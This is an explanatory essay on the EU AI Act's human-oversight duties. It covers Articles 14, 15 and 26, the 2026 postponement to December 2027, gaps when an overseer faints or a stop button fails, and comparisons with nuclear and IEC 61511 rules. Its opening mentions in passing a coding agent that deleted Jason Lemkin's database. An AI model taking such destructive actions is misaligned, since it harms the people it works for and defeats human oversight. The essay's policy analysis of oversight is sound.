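The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. It places its strictest duties on high-risk systems. These include AI used in hiring, policing and education, and AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying electricity, water and heating. Cars and aircraft mostly fall under separate EU laws. An ordinary coding agent, like the one that deleted Jason Lemkin's database, would not normally count as high-risk.

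The Act divides oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it at work.

Article 14 mainly applies to providers, who must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, spot malfunctions, ignore or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The oversight measures should match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting where it is used. For some systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

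Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A high-risk system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those from its interaction with people or other systems. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans", so such plans are one option among several.

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think using the system as instructed could create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay.

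None of these three articles applies yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amending regulation that summer postponed them by 16 months. The dates now in force are:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems in the Act's eight listed areas, such as hiring or critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into certain regulated products | August 2028 |

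Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the amendment left the oversight duties for the eight areas unchanged. Separate rules on telling people when they are dealing with AI took effect on schedule in August 2026. The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the expected date for the Act to take full effect.

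### When the overseer is missing

An AI system could be managing the pumps in a town's heating network when the only person assigned to oversee it faints. The EU AI Act does not state whether the system should then stop, hold its last setting or carry on, or how soon someone must take over. This could happen even if the provider had made oversight possible, as Article 14 requires, and the deployer had assigned someone competent, as Article 26 requires.

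The Act also does not address a broken interface. A provider could install a well-designed stop button that runs through the same network as everything else, so that one fault disables them all. The Act does not expressly require a heartbeat signal between the system and its overseer or regular tests of the button, and it does not define a "safe state". Software that ranks job applicants is easy to stop because the applications can wait, but a heating network in January needs some other arrangement to keep homes warm.

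A regulator could fill some of these gaps by interpretation. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee systems "during the period in which they are in use", which suggests that a system with no working interface should not be in use. The requirement that systems be resilient to faults could also cover a fault in the operator's screen. But a company would have good grounds to argue that Article 14 concerns how it designed the system, and that a design can comply even if a screen later breaks.

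Another weakness of the duty to suspend use is that it depends on the deployer having reason to suspect a risk, and a silent failure gives no such reason. The Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but a log helps during an outage only if someone or something is checking it.

### A person without the means to oversee

Critics of laws like this argue that they put a person in charge without making sure the person can do the job. Ben Green, a technology policy scholar at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in a 2022 paper. Green concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, so the policies can make flawed systems look acceptable. In Green's view, an agency should have to produce evidence that its form of oversight works before it adopts an algorithm.

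Article 14 of the AI Act asks providers to help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias, but Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions do not prevent it. A provider could therefore comply by adding a warning to the manual, which would change little.

The wording of Article 26 is stronger because it requires authority and support as well as training. But it sets no limit on how many systems one person may oversee or how long a shift may last, and it does not require the deployer to measure whether overseers catch errors. The safety driver in Uber's test car had the authority to brake, but the job made it hard to stay attentive.

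Other critics, including Raposo (2026) in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, think the law overregulates and already demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo describes the 2026 changes as more cosmetic than real. On that view, the delay gave the EU more time but did not fix the law. The two criticisms can be compatible, because a company can spend a great deal on documenting its oversight and still leave one tired person watching 40 screens.

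### The case for leaving it to standards

Defenders of the Act can reply that a general law has to be vague about such things, because it covers both exam-marking software and the safety components of power grids, and no single time limit could suit both. Laws also take a long time to write, and a detailed rule about stop buttons from 2024 might already be a poor fit for teams of AI agents.

US nuclear law is a good precedent for this approach. The binding regulation only requires each plant to have a standard scheme of emergency levels. The 15-minute limit for lost readings comes from industry guidance, and when the industry's view changed, the NRC endorsed a new version without amending the regulation. IEC 61511 leaves even more to the company. But in both cases someone eventually has to write down a specific trigger or time limit for each plant, and the NRC reviews a nuclear plant's scheme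 before the plant first operates. Most providers of high-risk AI, by contrast, will assess their own systems.

In the EU, two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are supposed to supply the details. Once the European Commission lists one of their standards in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements of the Act that the standard covers.

The standards are late, as the Commission originally asked for them by April 2025. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted faster procedures, aiming to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-1, also covers logging and transparency and was still a draft at the end of 2025. The Commission cited the missing standards when it proposed postponing the duties for high-risk AI systems.

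A good standard could answer many of the open design questions by making providers define a safe state for each use, test the stop function with the main interface disconnected, and specify what the system does if its overseer does not respond. But the presumption applies to requirements for the system itself, such as Articles 14 and 15, and not to the deployer's duties in Article 26. The defence is therefore weaker on staffing, because a provider could follow every standard and still sell the system to a company that assigns too few people to watch it.

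### Trigger, deadline, action and proof

| | US nuclear plants | IEC 61511 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Key readings unavailable in the control room; since 2024, NEI's model also requires a major upset | Staff bypass a safety function or detect a dangerous fault in it | No specific trigger for lost oversight; a suspected risk or a serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 minutes, then up to an hour to notify the NRC | Set by the company in advance | None for restoring oversight; "without undue delay" for reporting a risk |
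| Required action | Declare an emergency and notify the authorities | Provide substitute protection or bring the process to a safe state | Suspend use and inform the provider and authorities |
| Proof | Approved emergency plan and regular exercises | Hazard analysis, bypass records and tests | Provider's documents and assessment, and logs |

The nuclear rules have the clearest trigger and the shortest deadline, but the declaration they require mainly brings in help, and plant procedures have to restore the readings. IEC 61511 gives the most useful guidance on what to do next, because it lets the process continue only if something else is protecting it. The AI Act applies to far more kinds of system than either, but its text requires the least when supervision fails.

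The AI Act's deadlines for reporting serious incidents are also much longer. A provider generally has up to 15 days, with shorter limits for deaths and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. An incident counts as serious if it leads to harm, such as an injury or a breach of fundamental rights. If an overseer's screen fails for a whole day and no harm results, there is probably no serious incident to report. US grid operators, by comparison, must report a complete loss of monitoring or control that lasts 30 minutes, even if no customer loses power.

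Only the nuclear regime requires people to rehearse emergencies regularly. An exercise can reveal problems that a document review might miss, such as a wrong telephone number or a remote shutdown panel that nobody knows how to use. However, crews usually know that an exercise is coming, as pilots do with simulator sessions.

If the overseer's screen in the heating network went blank for 40 minutes while the pumps ran normally, a rule modelled on NEI's 2012 scheme would require the company to declare an emergency after 15 minutes and notify the authorities. A rule modelled on IEC 61511 would require it to send someone to read the gauges at the pumps, or to shut down the automatic control if nobody could go. Under the AI Act, the company would have to decide whether the blank screen created a risk serious enough to suspend use. If the screen froze on old readings instead, staff might take none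 of these steps because they would not know anything was wrong.

A provider can close part of this gap without waiting for a new law or standard. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, so the provider could specify there how long the system may run without a working display, who takes over, and how often to test the stop button. From December 2027, a deployer in one of the eight areas would be breaking the law if it ignored those instructions.
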